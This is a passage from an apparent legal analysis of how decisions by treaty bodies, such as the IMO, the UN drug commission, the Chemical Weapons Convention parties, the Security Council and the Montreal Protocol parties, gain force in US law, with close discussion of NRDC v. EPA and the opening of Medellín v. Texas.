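Alaska sued because the zone included some of its coast and more expensive fuel would raise shipping costs. The court dismissed the whole case. It held that Congress had intended the secretary's acceptance of an annex amendment to have domestic effect without another vote, and it rejected the claims that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power. It also held that judges could not review the decision to accept this amendment, partly because the Act contains no standard for judging it. Both sides agreed that the amendment, not EPA's rule, had created the zone.

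The case is the clearest American ruling that a treaty-body decision can become domestic law without a new statute, but other courts need not follow it because it is only a trial court's judgment. The United States had also proposed the zone, and a State Department official warned the court that abandoning it would damage American credibility. A secretary who disliked an amendment could object to it, so courts are unlikely to hear a case in which the executive resists one.

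### Drugs: the Attorney General must issue an order

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. Before adding a drug to a schedule, the Attorney General, who acts through the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), normally has to find that the drug has potential for abuse, obtain a medical evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and offer a formal hearing. If HHS recommends against control, the Attorney General cannot control the drug.

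Section 811(d)(1) of the U.S. Code bypasses all of this if control "is required by United States obligations" under treaties "in effect on October 27, 1970". The Attorney General then "shall issue an order controlling such drug". The order puts the drug in whichever schedule the Attorney General "deems most appropriate" to carry out the obligations.

The date fixes which treaties count, but not which drugs they cover. The most important of these treaties is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which, as a Justice Department opinion notes, the United States ratified in 1967. When the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs adds a substance to that convention's lists, it creates a new obligation under an old treaty, so the clause covers that substance too. The matching DEA regulation, *Control required under international treaty*, gives a different cut-off date, 1 May 1971, but the difference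 has no effect because the next UN drug convention did not enter into force until 1976.

The commission voted on 16 March 2017 to add two synthetic opioids, butyryl fentanyl and U-47700, to the convention's first schedule. DEA issued its order under section 811(d)(1) on 20 April 2018, 13 months later. The order was late, because a listing under the 1961 convention binds countries once they are notified. But DEA had already temporarily placed both drugs in Schedule I on its own initiative in 2016, so the delay left no gap in control.

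Section 811(d)(1) can require the Attorney General to tighten drug controls but not to loosen them, so the commission's vote on cannabis in December 2020 did not change American law.

*NORML v. DEA* (1977) concerned how much choice the treaty leaves. The National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) had petitioned in 1972 to end federal control of marijuana or move it to Schedule V. According to a Justice Department memo, DEA's predecessor refused to accept the petition, relying mainly on section 811(d) and a related clause. On that view, medical evidence no longer mattered once a treaty required any control.

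The D.C. Circuit disagreed. It read the Single Convention itself and concluded that the treaty sets a minimum level of control. Cannabis and cannabis resin had to be in Schedule I or II, because the looser schedules lacked controls that the treaty requires. The treaty requires much less for cannabis leaves, so the Attorney General had more discretion over them. The court held that wherever the treaty leaves a choice, the Attorney General must obtain HHS's medical evaluation before choosing.

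The minimum itself is still disputed. In 2024 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded that marijuana could move to Schedule III if DEA added regulations to cover what that schedule lacks. This is looser than the court's view in 1977. Much can depend on whether the government considers a schedule alone or all its rules together.

The 1970 cut-off excludes the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, so Congress wrote a separate procedure for it in 1978. HHS must publish notice of a proposed listing and take public comments before the UN vote, when they can still affect the American position. HHS's recommendation is then "binding on the representative of the United States" in the discussions.

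After the vote, HHS checks whether existing American controls are enough. If they are not and HHS agrees with the listing, it recommends ordinary scheduling proceedings, including a hearing. If it disagrees, it can ask the State Department to claim the convention's partial exemption and to seek a review by the Economic and Social Council. When the ordinary proceedings will take longer than the convention's 180 days, the Attorney General "shall issue a temporary order" that puts the drug in Schedule IV or V and meets the country's minimum obligations. The Attorney General must also issue an order meeting the minimum obligations after the United States claims the partial exemption. The power to issue these orders is separate from the emergency scheduling power that the Supreme Court upheld in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

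This is probably the most carefully designed of the five systems. It lets the government disagree with a UN decision and argue about the right level of control without missing the deadline. The import rules in the U.S. Code are linked more directly to the treaty. Under them, some lightly controlled drugs need whatever import permits the convention requires if they appear in its first or second schedule.

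Pennington and Zorn (2023), in *The Controlled Substances Act*, argue that section 811(d)(1) is an unconstitutional delegation to an international body. Their argument is strongest against the duty to control a drug at all, because the American official still chooses its schedule.

### Chemical weapons: a frozen list beside a current one

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Annex on Chemicals has three schedules, and Schedule 1 lists the chemicals with the fewest peaceful uses. The schedules determine which chemicals states must declare and open to international inspection. The parties can change the schedules through a simplified procedure, and changes bind all parties 180 days after formal notice, with no opt-out.

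The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 refers to these schedules in two inconsistent ways. It defines "Schedule 1 chemical agent" by static incorporation, copying out the list as it then stood, from sarin to ricin. But for toxic chemicals and precursors in general, it notes only that those subject to verification "are listed in schedules contained in the Annex on Chemicals", without giving a date or specifying whether this covers later versions.

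The difference became important after attackers used a novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018. On 27 November 2019 the parties approved two proposals to add novichoks and a group of carbamate nerve agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research. The list copied into the American statute still includes none of these chemicals, so parts of the Act that depend on the term "Schedule 1 chemical agent" will not cover them until Congress acts.

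Making a novichok as a weapon is still illegal in the United States because the ban does not depend on the schedules. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the criminal provisions cover any toxic chemical unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable amount. "Toxic" means able to cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its effect on life processes. The frozen list therefore matters much less than it would if Congress had tied the ban to it.

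A broad definition also causes difficulties in court. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the statute against a woman who had put irritant chemicals on a rival's car and letterbox. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime. The decision limited the ban but did not concern the power to change the treaty's lists.

Agencies handle declarations and inspections. The Act authorises the president to implement the convention and to choose which agencies issue and revise the rules. A 1999 executive order gave much of this work to the Commerce Department. The Act sets no deadline for matching the treaty's schedules and does not clearly require a rule after each change, so the international decision mainly permits the agency to act.

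In August 2019, before the vote, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019), asked companies how adding five families of chemicals would affect them. It added the new Schedule 1 chemicals to its regulations on 7 January 2021, 13 months after the vote and seven months after the change became binding. During those seven months, its rules did not require companies to declare the new chemicals, although hardly any company would have had them.

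A change that attracts less attention can take much longer to implement. In December 2009 the parties agreed on guidelines for when companies must declare mixtures containing small amounts of the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) lowered the American concentration threshold for declaring those mixtures on 3 July 2023, more than 13 years later.

### Sanctions: the president may act

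Section 5 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 applies when the Security Council calls on the United States to carry out measures short of armed force. It covers measures that the Council "has decided, or may hereafter decide", so its reference to Council decisions is openly dynamic. The president "may" then regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications with the target country "to the extent necessary to apply such measures", notwithstanding "the provisions of any other law".

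The word "may" means that a Council decision alone does not bind American banks or traders. The decision lets the president act without a new statute, but the president can decline to do so, even though that would put the United States in breach of the UN Charter. The power is also limited in subject matter, so when the Council required states to surrender suspects to the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, the United States relied on separate legislation that Congress passed in 1996.

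A president who wants to act can use section 5 very quickly. The Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq in Resolution 661 on 6 August 1990, and on 9 August President George H. W. Bush issued two executive orders under both section 5 and an American emergency-powers statute. But Bush had already used the emergency-powers statute to freeze Iraqi assets on 2 August, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Treasury issued detailed regulations in January 1991.

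Rhodesia is the better test because American politicians were divided over the sanctions. The UN Security Council imposed its first binding sanctions on the breakaway white-minority government in December 1966, and President Lyndon Johnson applied them by executive order 20 days later. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which in effect required the government to let in Rhodesian chrome. Opponents sued, and in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) the D.C. Circuit accepted that the imports violated the country's UN obligations but refused to stop them, because Congress can override a treaty in domestic law. The breach continued until Congress restored the president's authority to enforce the sanctions in March 1977.

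### Notice, comment and the exceptions

When a treaty body's decision requires an American rule, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually governs how an agency writes it. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments and then publishes the final rule with an explanation. This notice-and-comment rulemaking is awkward for a decision that already binds the country, because comments can no longer change the international limit. They can still affect anything the treaty leaves open, such as which companies bear the cost.

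An agency can skip the public-comment procedure to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". Courts do not apply this exception to every rule with an international aspect. The federal appeals court in New York has asked whether public comment would cause "definitely undesirable international consequences". An agency has a stronger case when its rule carries out a specific international agreement. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. Pena* (1994), the D.C. Circuit allowed regulators to skip public comment on a rule recognising Mexican truck drivers' licences because the rule implemented an agreement with Mexico.

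The executive now reads the foreign affairs exception much more broadly. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. On that reading, many rules about wildlife imports or chemical exports would need no comment period. Courts may well reject such a broad claim, because they interpret the statute containing the exception for themselves.

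Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause", when the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The "unnecessary" ground fits a rule that copies an international list word for word, since the agency has nothing to decide, but it is much harder to apply to a rule that divides a national limit among companies. Courts read the exception narrowly, and an agency that waited a year after an international vote would struggle to claim an emergency.

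Some of the five statutes avoid the problem. Section 811(d)(1) lets the Attorney General issue an order without the usual drug-scheduling procedures. The president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so an executive order under section 5 needs no comment period. A new CITES listing needs no rule.

Agencies can also take comments before the international vote. EPA published its draft sulphur rule seven months before the IMO adopted the zone and took comments for a month. It answered them in December 2009, so it could publish the final rule five weeks after the vote. This works only if the agency can predict the outcome, which was easier here because the United States had written half the proposal.

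### Judicial review after *Loper Bright*

Courts can generally still review a rule that an agency issued without a comment period. They can set it aside if it is "arbitrary", exceeds the agency's powers or breaks another law. They can also order an agency to take action that it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but only if the law requires that specific action. Whether a statute says "shall" or "may" therefore affects what a court can order. Someone could ask a court to make DEA issue an order for a drug that the 1961 convention requires states to control, but would have little chance of forcing the president to apply sanctions.

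Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a practice called *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may consider an agency's expertise and consistent past views. Earlier judgments that relied on *Chevron* remain valid.

The change matters most for clauses that do not specify which version of an international list applies. The Fish and Wildlife Service can no longer expect a court to accept its view that "the appendices thereto" includes new listings just because that view is reasonable. The agency would probably still win, given the purpose of the Act and 50 years of practice. The ship-pollution statute is safer because Congress included later amendments in the definition.

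*Loper Bright* leaves in place discretion that Congress has clearly given. The Attorney General still chooses the schedule that he or she "deems most appropriate", within the limits of the treaty. Whether a treaty "requires" control is a legal question for the court, as it already was in *NORML v. DEA*, which predates *Chevron* by seven years. Courts may still give weight to the executive's reading of the treaty, as they long have, because *Loper Bright* did not address that practice. They have not settled how the practice fits with *Loper Bright* when a statute incorporates a treaty.

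Murray (2025), in *Avoiding Another Kyoto*, argues that a challenge like Alaska's would now probably succeed against the IMO's plan to price ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Murray starts from the wording of the ship-pollution statute, which says that the president may "accept" some amendments and that the secretary of state may declare "nonacceptance", but allows only "appropriate action" on annex amendments. Murray reasons that Congress could easily have said so if it had meant to let the secretary accept annex amendments without anyone else's approval.

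This is a fair point about the text, but the end of *Chevron* adds little to it. The Alaska court relied on long practice and what it considered the statute's plain meaning, not on deference to an agency's reading. The pricing scheme's size is a greater danger to it, because the Supreme Court now requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of major economic importance.

### How long the American step takes

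The delays vary from three days to more than 13 years:

| International decision | American step | Delay after the decision | Timing against the binding date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq embargo, 6 August 1990 | Executive orders, 9 August 1990 | 3 days | 3 days after |
| North American sulphur zone, 26 March 2010 | EPA rule, 30 April 2010 | 5 weeks | 15 months before |
| Rosewood listing, meeting ended 4 October 2016 | None needed | 90 days, set by the treaty | Same day |
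| Two opioids, 16 March 2017 | DEA order, 20 April 2018 | 13 months | Late, but DEA already controlled both |
| Novichoks and carbamates, 27 November 2019 | Commerce rule, 7 January 2021 | 13 months | 7 months after |
| Guidelines on Schedule 2 mixtures, December 2009 | Commerce rule, 3 July 2023 | More than 13 years | No fixed date |

EPA's 2009 rule on HCFCs took 27 months, which falls between the last two. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a legal duty does not make an agency act quickly. DEA took more than a year to do what the law required, while the president acted on Iraq in three days without being obliged to. Urgency and preparation seem to affect speed more than a duty does. A duty does provide a remedy if the government refuses to act, but none of these cases tested it because the government was willing each time.

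The five statutes compare as follows:

| Statute | Reference to the international list | Who acts | Effect of a new decision | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered Species Act | Treated as dynamic, though the text gives no version | Nobody, unless the government enters a reservation | Applies at once when binding | Disputes over shipments; apparently no ruling on delegation |
| Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships | Dynamic, for amendments in force for the United States | Secretary of state, who can object | Applies at once when binding | *Alaska v. Kerry* (2013): challenge dismissed |
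| Controlled Substances Act | Dynamic lists, under treaties in effect in 1970; separate procedure for the 1971 convention | Attorney General, with HHS | Official must ensure at least the minimum control | *NORML v. DEA* (1977): treaty sets a minimum and leaves some choice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act | Static Schedule 1 list; undated reference to the annex | Commerce for declarations; Congress for its own list | Agency may revise its rules; statutory list stays the same | *Bond v. United States* (2014): ban read narrowly; lists not at issue |
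| UN Participation Act, section 5 | Dynamic, for present and future Council measures | President | President may act | *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972): Congress may override the obligation |

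## NRDC v. EPA: decisions the statute does not mention

The parties to the Montreal Protocol take many decisions that are neither adjustments nor amendments, and the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol does not mention them. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the D.C. Circuit held that one group of these decisions was not American law, even though the Act required EPA to comply with the protocol. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued because it thought EPA was allowing more methyl bromide than the parties' decisions permitted. Very few American judgments deal with this kind of decision, so lawyers have drawn many conclusions from this one, including some it does not support.

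### What the parties decided for 2005

Article 2H(5) of the Montreal Protocol bans developed countries from producing or consuming methyl bromide from 2005, except "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" the amount needed for uses they agree are critical. The Clean Air Act lets EPA exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

The parties adopted criteria for the exception in 1997, in Decision IX/6. The D.C. Circuit summarised them in its first opinion in the case, *Nat Resrc Def Cncl v. EPA* (2006). A use is critical if going without methyl bromide would significantly disrupt a market and no feasible alternative exists. Even then, a country may allow new production only if users have taken all technically and economically feasible steps to reduce the amount they need, and existing stocks cannot supply enough methyl bromide of adequate quality.

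EPA invited applications from users in May 2002, and in February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses. The parties deadlocked over countries' requests that November and had to call an extraordinary meeting. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for 2005, of which 7,659 could be new production and imports and 1,283 had to come from stocks. UNEP's *Decision Ex.I/3* records these amounts and adds that each country "should ensure" that it applies the criteria of Decision IX/6 and that its procedures "take into account available stocks".

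EPA issued its rule in December 2004 and adopted the parties' two figures in full. NRDC argued that the figures were maximums and that EPA should have authorised less. It also objected that the rule let other users draw on the stocks.

| | The parties' decisions | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| New production and imports | At most 7,659 tonnes, and only if stocks are insufficient | 7,659 tonnes, with no further deduction for stocks |
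| Total for critical uses | At most 8,942 tonnes, after all feasible steps to reduce use | 8,942 tonnes, without asking again whether less would do |
| Who may use the stocks | Critical users only, according to NRDC, though the decisions do not expressly state this | Other users as well |

EPA would not disclose the size of the stocks while companies were in court to keep it secret, but the evidence suggested that they were at least as large as the whole critical-use allowance for 2005. On NRDC's reading of the decisions, the United States might have needed little or no new production that year. EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed amounts and that the rest of the decisions was "hortatory", meaning that it encouraged countries to act but did not oblige them to.

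In March 2006 the court dismissed the case because NRDC had not shown enough risk of harm to its members. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of that ruling, says the court thereby avoided "novel and difficult issues". NRDC asked for a rehearing, and EPA's expert then told the court that the risk should have been measured over a lifetime, not year by year. EPA put the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at 1 in 129,000, and an industry group put it at 1 in 200,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably develop cancer because of the rule. The court decided this was enough to hear the case, and on 29 August 2006 it withdrew its first opinion and ruled for EPA.

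### How the court reached its answer

Both sides agreed that the decisions were not adjustments, so the Act's definition did not directly cover them. NRDC argued that the decisions still limited indirectly what EPA could exempt, because the Act requires EPA to follow the protocol and the protocol leaves the parties to settle how far the exception goes.

Judge Raymond Randolph, writing for the court, thought this raised "serious constitutional questions". If courts could enforce the decisions like statutes, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent.

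Randolph did not decide whether the Constitution forbids either of these. The court relied on constitutional avoidance, the rule that if one plausible reading of a statute raises a serious constitutional doubt, judges choose another plausible reading that does not. The rule lets judges avoid striking down a statute, and Congress can still pass a clearer one if it wanted the reading they rejected. But courts can read a statute narrowly for decades because of a doubt that no court has found to be justified.

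A court can avoid a constitutional question only if the statute has another plausible reading, and most of the opinion defends one. Randolph read the Act and the protocol together as creating an "ongoing international political commitment", which governments enforce by negotiating with each other.

Nothing in the protocol suggests that such decisions bind domestic courts, and the only condition Article 2H(5) places on the exception is the parties' agreement. Courts can use the parties' later agreements to interpret an ambiguous treaty term, but Randolph found no such term here. The details of the exception were "nonexistent", and the decisions supplied them.

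He called the article an "agreement to agree", which courts usually refuse to enforce in contract law. Any later agreement between the parties would be enforceable only if it was itself a contract. Between countries, that means a treaty, and nobody thought the decisions were treaties.

The parties' behaviour also seemed to support him. They met in 2005 to set exemptions for 2006, well after EPA had issued its rule. They neither criticised the United States nor started the protocol's procedure for countries that break their obligations.

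Randolph illustrated this with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, France and Germany agree to save fossil fuel but do not specify how. Their representatives later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour on major highways. He wrote, "No one would say that United States law has thus been made."

The court also discussed an earlier case, brought by Americans living in Nicaragua, in which it had refused to measure American policy against a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Randolph thought that case "highly suggestive" but admitted an important difference, which was that in NRDC Congress had told EPA to follow the Montreal Protocol.

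### Judge Edwards's narrower view

Judge Harry Edwards agreed that NRDC should lose but wrote separately to describe the holding as "precise and limited". He thought it was enough that the protocol does not suggest that these decisions bind domestic courts, and that the decisions do not interpret any ambiguous words in the protocol. He did not rely on the constitutional doubts.

Edwards also rejected the Nicaragua case as a guide. Congress had funded the Nicaraguan rebels after the international judgment, and a later statute overrides an earlier treaty in domestic law, but nobody claimed that Congress had overridden the Montreal Protocol. He thought *Day v. Trans World Airlines* (1975) was a closer comparison. In that case, another appeals court used a later agreement among airlines to decide what a treaty meant by "embarking". The agreement helped explain a word already in the treaty, but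 NRDC could point to no such word.

He left open whether the United States must obey an international tribunal's rulings at home once it has agreed to accept them. The parties to the protocol were not acting as a tribunal.

### The missing third category

The opinion treats the decisions as either enforceable in an American court or merely political. Duncan Hollis pointed out in *NRDC v. EPA*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, that a decision can also bind the United States internationally without being enforceable in its courts. Hollis had been a lawyer for the American delegation at the 2003 and 2004 meetings and had never heard anyone there suggest that the decisions entirely lacked legal force.

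This criticism is right. A case note published by the American Society of International Law, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* (2007), gives Security Council resolutions as an obvious example of the missing category. The D.C. Circuit had accepted in *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976) that such a resolution could bind the country and still be unenforceable by citizens without a statute.

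But adding the third category does not justify the result. John Knox, another international lawyer, pointed out why in a comment on Hollis's post. EPA can grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". If the decisions are binding obligations under the protocol, an exemption that breaks them does not seem consistent with it, and the statute would then make the decisions enforceable. The "political commitment" label let the court avoid this problem, which may be why the opinion uses it.

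The court had a safer way to reject NRDC's claims about the conditions. Congress defined the protocol to include adjustments and amendments, and it could easily have added decisions. The court could have held that the Act leaves decisions out, without addressing their international status.

### The quota and its conditions

That safer argument works for the conditions but not for the quota of 7,659 tonnes. Article 2H(5) is part of the protocol as Congress defined it, and it sets a limit of zero except where the parties permit more. To apply that limit, a court only needs to determine, as a matter of fact, how much the parties permitted, and it can do so without treating their decision as a law. If they permitted 7,659 tonnes, the article itself bans anything above that. If their decision had no legal effect, EPA would have had no basis for exempting anything.

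The American government seems to have seen the quota in much the same way. A draft that the United States submitted to the 2004 meeting, reproduced in UNEP's *Annex III*, states that Article 2H "contemplates" a separate decision by the parties on how much production to permit. Hollis also read EPA's defence as implying that the quota had international legal effect and that only the guidelines were political.

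Whether the parties may attach conditions to a quota is a further question, which, as the Society's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency. 464 F.3d 1* points out, the court did not reach. The United States argued that they could only permit production or refuse it. NRDC argued that they could also set terms. The wording of UNEP's decision gives each side something:

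- The parties permitted the agreed amounts "subject to the conditions" in a companion decision. But the first condition in that companion, also published by UNEP, is only that countries "should" report on alternatives.
- Countries "shall prohibit" the use of stocks that would push critical uses above the agreed total. This is plainly an order, but it covers only the listed critical uses, so it did not stop EPA from letting other people use the stocks.
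- The paragraph on which NRDC mainly relied has "should ensure", while the preamble describes exemptions that "must fully comply" with Decision IX/6.

EPA probably had the better argument about the conditions, because the parties used "shall" elsewhere but not in the paragraph that mattered most. The court never decided whether the rule violated the decisions, so it could have ruled for EPA on this ground too.

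EPA had used exactly the quota, so the court did not have to rule on a breach of it. But the court's "agreement to agree" reasoning covers the amounts and types of use that the parties permit, as well as the conditions, which is why Hollis worried that EPA could now ignore the limits entirely. If EPA had allowed 12,000 tonnes of new production, the opinion's language would have favoured EPA, but the text of Article 2H(5) would have been strongly against EPA. A later court could fairly treat the opinion's language as broader than the case required.

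### How well the other reasons hold up

The speed-limit example is misleading because it leaves out the features that made NRDC's case plausible. Steven Cotter, then a law student, observed in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power* (2008) that the imaginary treaty neither mentions speed limits nor bans anything, while the protocol bans methyl bromide and lets the parties agree on exceptions. A fairer example would be a treaty that banned driving above 45 miles per hour except on roads the parties chose to exempt, and an American statute that let an agency grant exemptions only as far as the treaty allowed. Many people would then say that an agency that exempted other roads had broken American law.

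Cotter weakens the argument by overstating it. The article says EPA allowed 8,942 tonnes of new production, but that total included stocks. It also relies on the protocol's sentence that certain decisions "shall be binding on all Parties", but that sentence is about adjustments.

The contract argument is only partly convincing. Courts refuse to enforce an agreement to agree mainly because the parties may never agree, and judges should not invent the terms for them. Here the parties had already agreed and written down the numbers. Randolph answers that the later agreement must be a treaty to count. He assumes that a treaty cannot authorise its parties to settle details later with legal effect, but treaties often do so.

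The evidence from the parties' conduct is weaker still. As Hollis pointed out, they may not have complained because they thought EPA had complied. Diplomats also have many reasons not to accuse a large country of a breach. When the parties set the 2006 exemptions, they again wrote in UNEP's *Decision Ex.II/1* that exemptions "must fully comply" with Decision IX/6, which suggests they did not regard those criteria as optional.

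The court raised the constitutional question of whether Congress can delegate to international bodies but did not decide it. People misreport this part of the ruling most often. Julian Ku, whose work the court cited, first described the ruling on the legal blog Opinio Juris as "rejecting what it suggested would be an impermissible delegation". *Delegation to International Treaty Organizations*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, another legal blog, was more careful and noted that the case does not directly hold that Congress cannot delegate to such bodies.

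In practice, though, a court's doubt can have almost the same effect as a rule. A Harvard Law Review note, *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), argues that the court in effect required Congress to speak clearly before an international body's decisions could have domestic force, even though it would arguably have accepted the same grant of power to an American agency. The note also argues that the Act's language is already unambiguous. That goes too far, since the Act clearly adopts the protocol but never mentions decisions taken under it.

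Congress could have met such a requirement in a few words. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2005) describes EU rules that cited Decision IX/6 by name and allowed critical uses of methyl bromide only under its criteria.

### Would *Charming Betsy* have helped NRDC?

American courts have another rule for interpreting statutes that would have supported the opposite conclusion. It comes from *Murray v. Schooner Charming Betsy* (1804), in which an American naval captain had seized a ship under a statute that banned trade with France. The owner had been an American but had become a subject of Denmark, which was neutral. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that courts should never read a statute to violate international law "if any other possible construction remains", and the Supreme Court held that the ban did not cover this ship.

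In the methyl bromide dispute, the *Charming Betsy* canon would favour reading "consistent with the Montreal Protocol" to include decisions taken under the Protocol, because excluding them would let EPA put the United States in breach. The opinion never mentions the canon. Once the court had called the decisions political commitments, there was no international obligation to which the canon could apply, so NRDC would first have needed to win the argument about the third category.

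NRDC would then have had to overcome the wording of the conditions. If "should ensure" only encourages countries to act, EPA's rule did not breach any obligation and the canon would not apply. The two rules of interpretation would also have conflicted, since one reading of the statute risked violating a treaty and the other risked violating the Constitution. Courts have no settled way to resolve such a conflict, but judges who take the constitutional doubt seriously will probably give it priority, because the Constitution outranks both statutes and treaties.

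NRDC also had stronger support than a judge-made canon, because section 7671m(b) forbids reading Title VI to weaken the country's duties under the protocol. The court cited this section as a reason the Nicaragua case might be different, but did not explain why it did not help NRDC. So the canon would probably not have changed the result on the conditions. It would matter more if EPA exceeded a quota, because the obligation is much clearer there and the text of Article 2H(5) already supports the same result.

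An older decision, *Defenders of Wildlife v. Endangered Species Scientific Authority* (1981), might have served NRDC better than either. As Gleason (2013) describes it in *Alaska v. Kerry*, the Alaskan fuel case, the D.C. Circuit checked American export quotas for bobcats against the wildlife convention, CITES, because Congress had told the agency to carry out its functions under that convention. The 2006 opinion does not discuss this decision. It would have supported NRDC without settling the matter, because it concerned the text of a treaty and not later decisions.

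### What the ruling leaves open for adjustments

The holding does not cover adjustments, and the court's main reasons apply poorly to them. The protocol expressly makes adjustments binding on every party, and Congress named them in the statute. Randolph wrote that side agreements are not the law of the land "without congressional action", which implies that congressional action could change that.

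The version of Article 2H that the court applied, including the ban from 2005 and the exception for critical uses, came from the 1997 adjustment, which the Senate never voted on. The court treated it as part of the protocol without hesitation. This is further evidence that an adjustment can have domestic effect without legislative approval, but it is limited because Congress had approved the resulting schedule in 1998. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the adjustment would have been part of the protocol without that approval.

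A company that objected to a stricter adjustment could still quote the court's constitutional passage almost word for word, because an adjustment, too, is either a rule that Congress let foreigners write or a change to a treaty without the Senate's consent. Knox suggested that the court's reasoning left it only bad options if someone claimed that EPA had failed to follow an adjustment. The court would have to either call adjustments political commitments, contradicting the plain text of the protocol, or face the constitutional problem.

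EPA must issue a rule before a stricter adjustment applies to companies, so a court could hold that Congress gave the task to an American agency and that the parties' vote only triggers it. This would not fully answer the objection, because the statute gives EPA no choice about whether to act.

### How later courts have used the case

Courts have often cited the ruling, but mostly on how much risk of harm a person must show in order to sue, and they have rarely tested its treaty holding. An online copy of the D.C. Circuit's opinion comes with a list of later cases through 2025, and nearly all of them cite the ruling on the risk question. A Supreme Court dissent did the same in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a case about surveillance.

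*Alaska v. Kerry* is the most useful comparison, though Judge Gleason does not appear to have relied on *NRDC v. EPA* in deciding it. The ship-pollution statute expressly covers later amendments, so Gleason could not interpret it in a way that avoided the constitutional challenge and had to decide that challenge. A court hearing a case about a Montreal adjustment would be in much the same position, except that the secretary of state has no power to object to an adjustment. That power helped the government in *Alaska*.

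In a 2008 case about the Coast Guard, discussed in Opinio Juris' *Don't Blame Us, the United Nations Made Us Do It* (2008), the court repeated that federal agencies may not hand their decisions to outside bodies, private or foreign, without positive evidence that Congress allowed it. An agency therefore cannot defend a rule merely by pointing to an international vote. As in the 2006 ruling, the international body had no power in American law beyond what Congress had clearly given it.

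*NRDC v. EPA* remains good law in the D.C. Circuit, though other appeals courts may disagree with it. The court interpreted the statute without deferring to EPA, so the end of *Chevron* deference does not weaken the ruling.

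## Medellín v. Texas and the question of direct effect

In the American examples so far, international decisions have gained domestic force only through statutes passed by Congress. A lawyer could argue that no statute is needed, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes "all Treaties" part of "the supreme Law of the Land", alongside federal statutes and the Constitution itself. If the Senate has approved a treaty that obliges the United States to follow an international body's later decisions, then perhaps each decision becomes American law as soon as the body makes it. Lawyers call this direct effect.

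In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected that argument as applied to a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). It does not appear to have ruled on the argument as applied to a vote by a treaty's parties, such as a vote to lower a limit in an annex, so lawyers have to work out how much of the Court's reasoning applies to such votes.

### Foster v. Neilson: a promise or a rule

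Courts can't enforce every treaty directly, even though the Supremacy Clause makes treaties the supreme law of the land. Chief Justice John Marshall explained why in *Foster v. Neilson* (1829). The 1819 treaty in which Spain ceded Florida to the United States provided that Spain's earlier land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to their holders. This could mean that the treaty itself confirmed the grants or that Congress would confirm them later, and Marshall chose the second reading. He wrote that a treaty is equal to a statute when it "operates of itself without the aid of any legislative provision". Lawyers now call such a treaty self-executing. When a treaty only promises a future act, the legislature must perform that act before a court can apply the treaty.

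Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman*, the Court considered the treaty again. This time the lawyers showed it the Spanish text, which was equally authentic. The tense of the verb in that text suggested that the treaty confirmed the land grants "by force of the instrument itself", so Marshall now held that the treaty was self-executing.

American courts went on to enforce many treaties directly. According to *International Law at a Crossroads*, the treaties in the Supreme Court's cases up to the early twentieth century protected four kinds of private rights: contracts, property and inheritance, freedom from detention, and carrying on a trade. Those cases are unlike most treaty-body decisions. A foreign creditor or shopkeeper usually relied on a treaty to escape a state's law, whereas a decision lowering the limit on a chemical, for example, prohibits something a company was free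 to do.

### The *Avena* judgment

A Texas court convicted José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican who had lived in the United States since preschool, of murdering two teenage girls in Houston in 1993, and sentenced him to death. The police had not told him that he could contact the Mexican consulate, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations required (a separate treaty from the Vienna conventions on treaty law and on ozone). He did not raise this at his trial or on his first appeal, and Texas's rules bar claims that a prisoner raises too late.

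Mexico sued the United States at the ICJ on behalf of Medellín and others. In March 2004 the ICJ held in *Avena* that the United States had breached the convention and owed 51 named Mexicans "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, even if their claims came too late under state rules. It let the United States choose how to provide this review. On 28 February 2005 President George W. Bush signed a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the judgment. A week later the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Optional Protocol, the agreement that had let Mexico bring the case.

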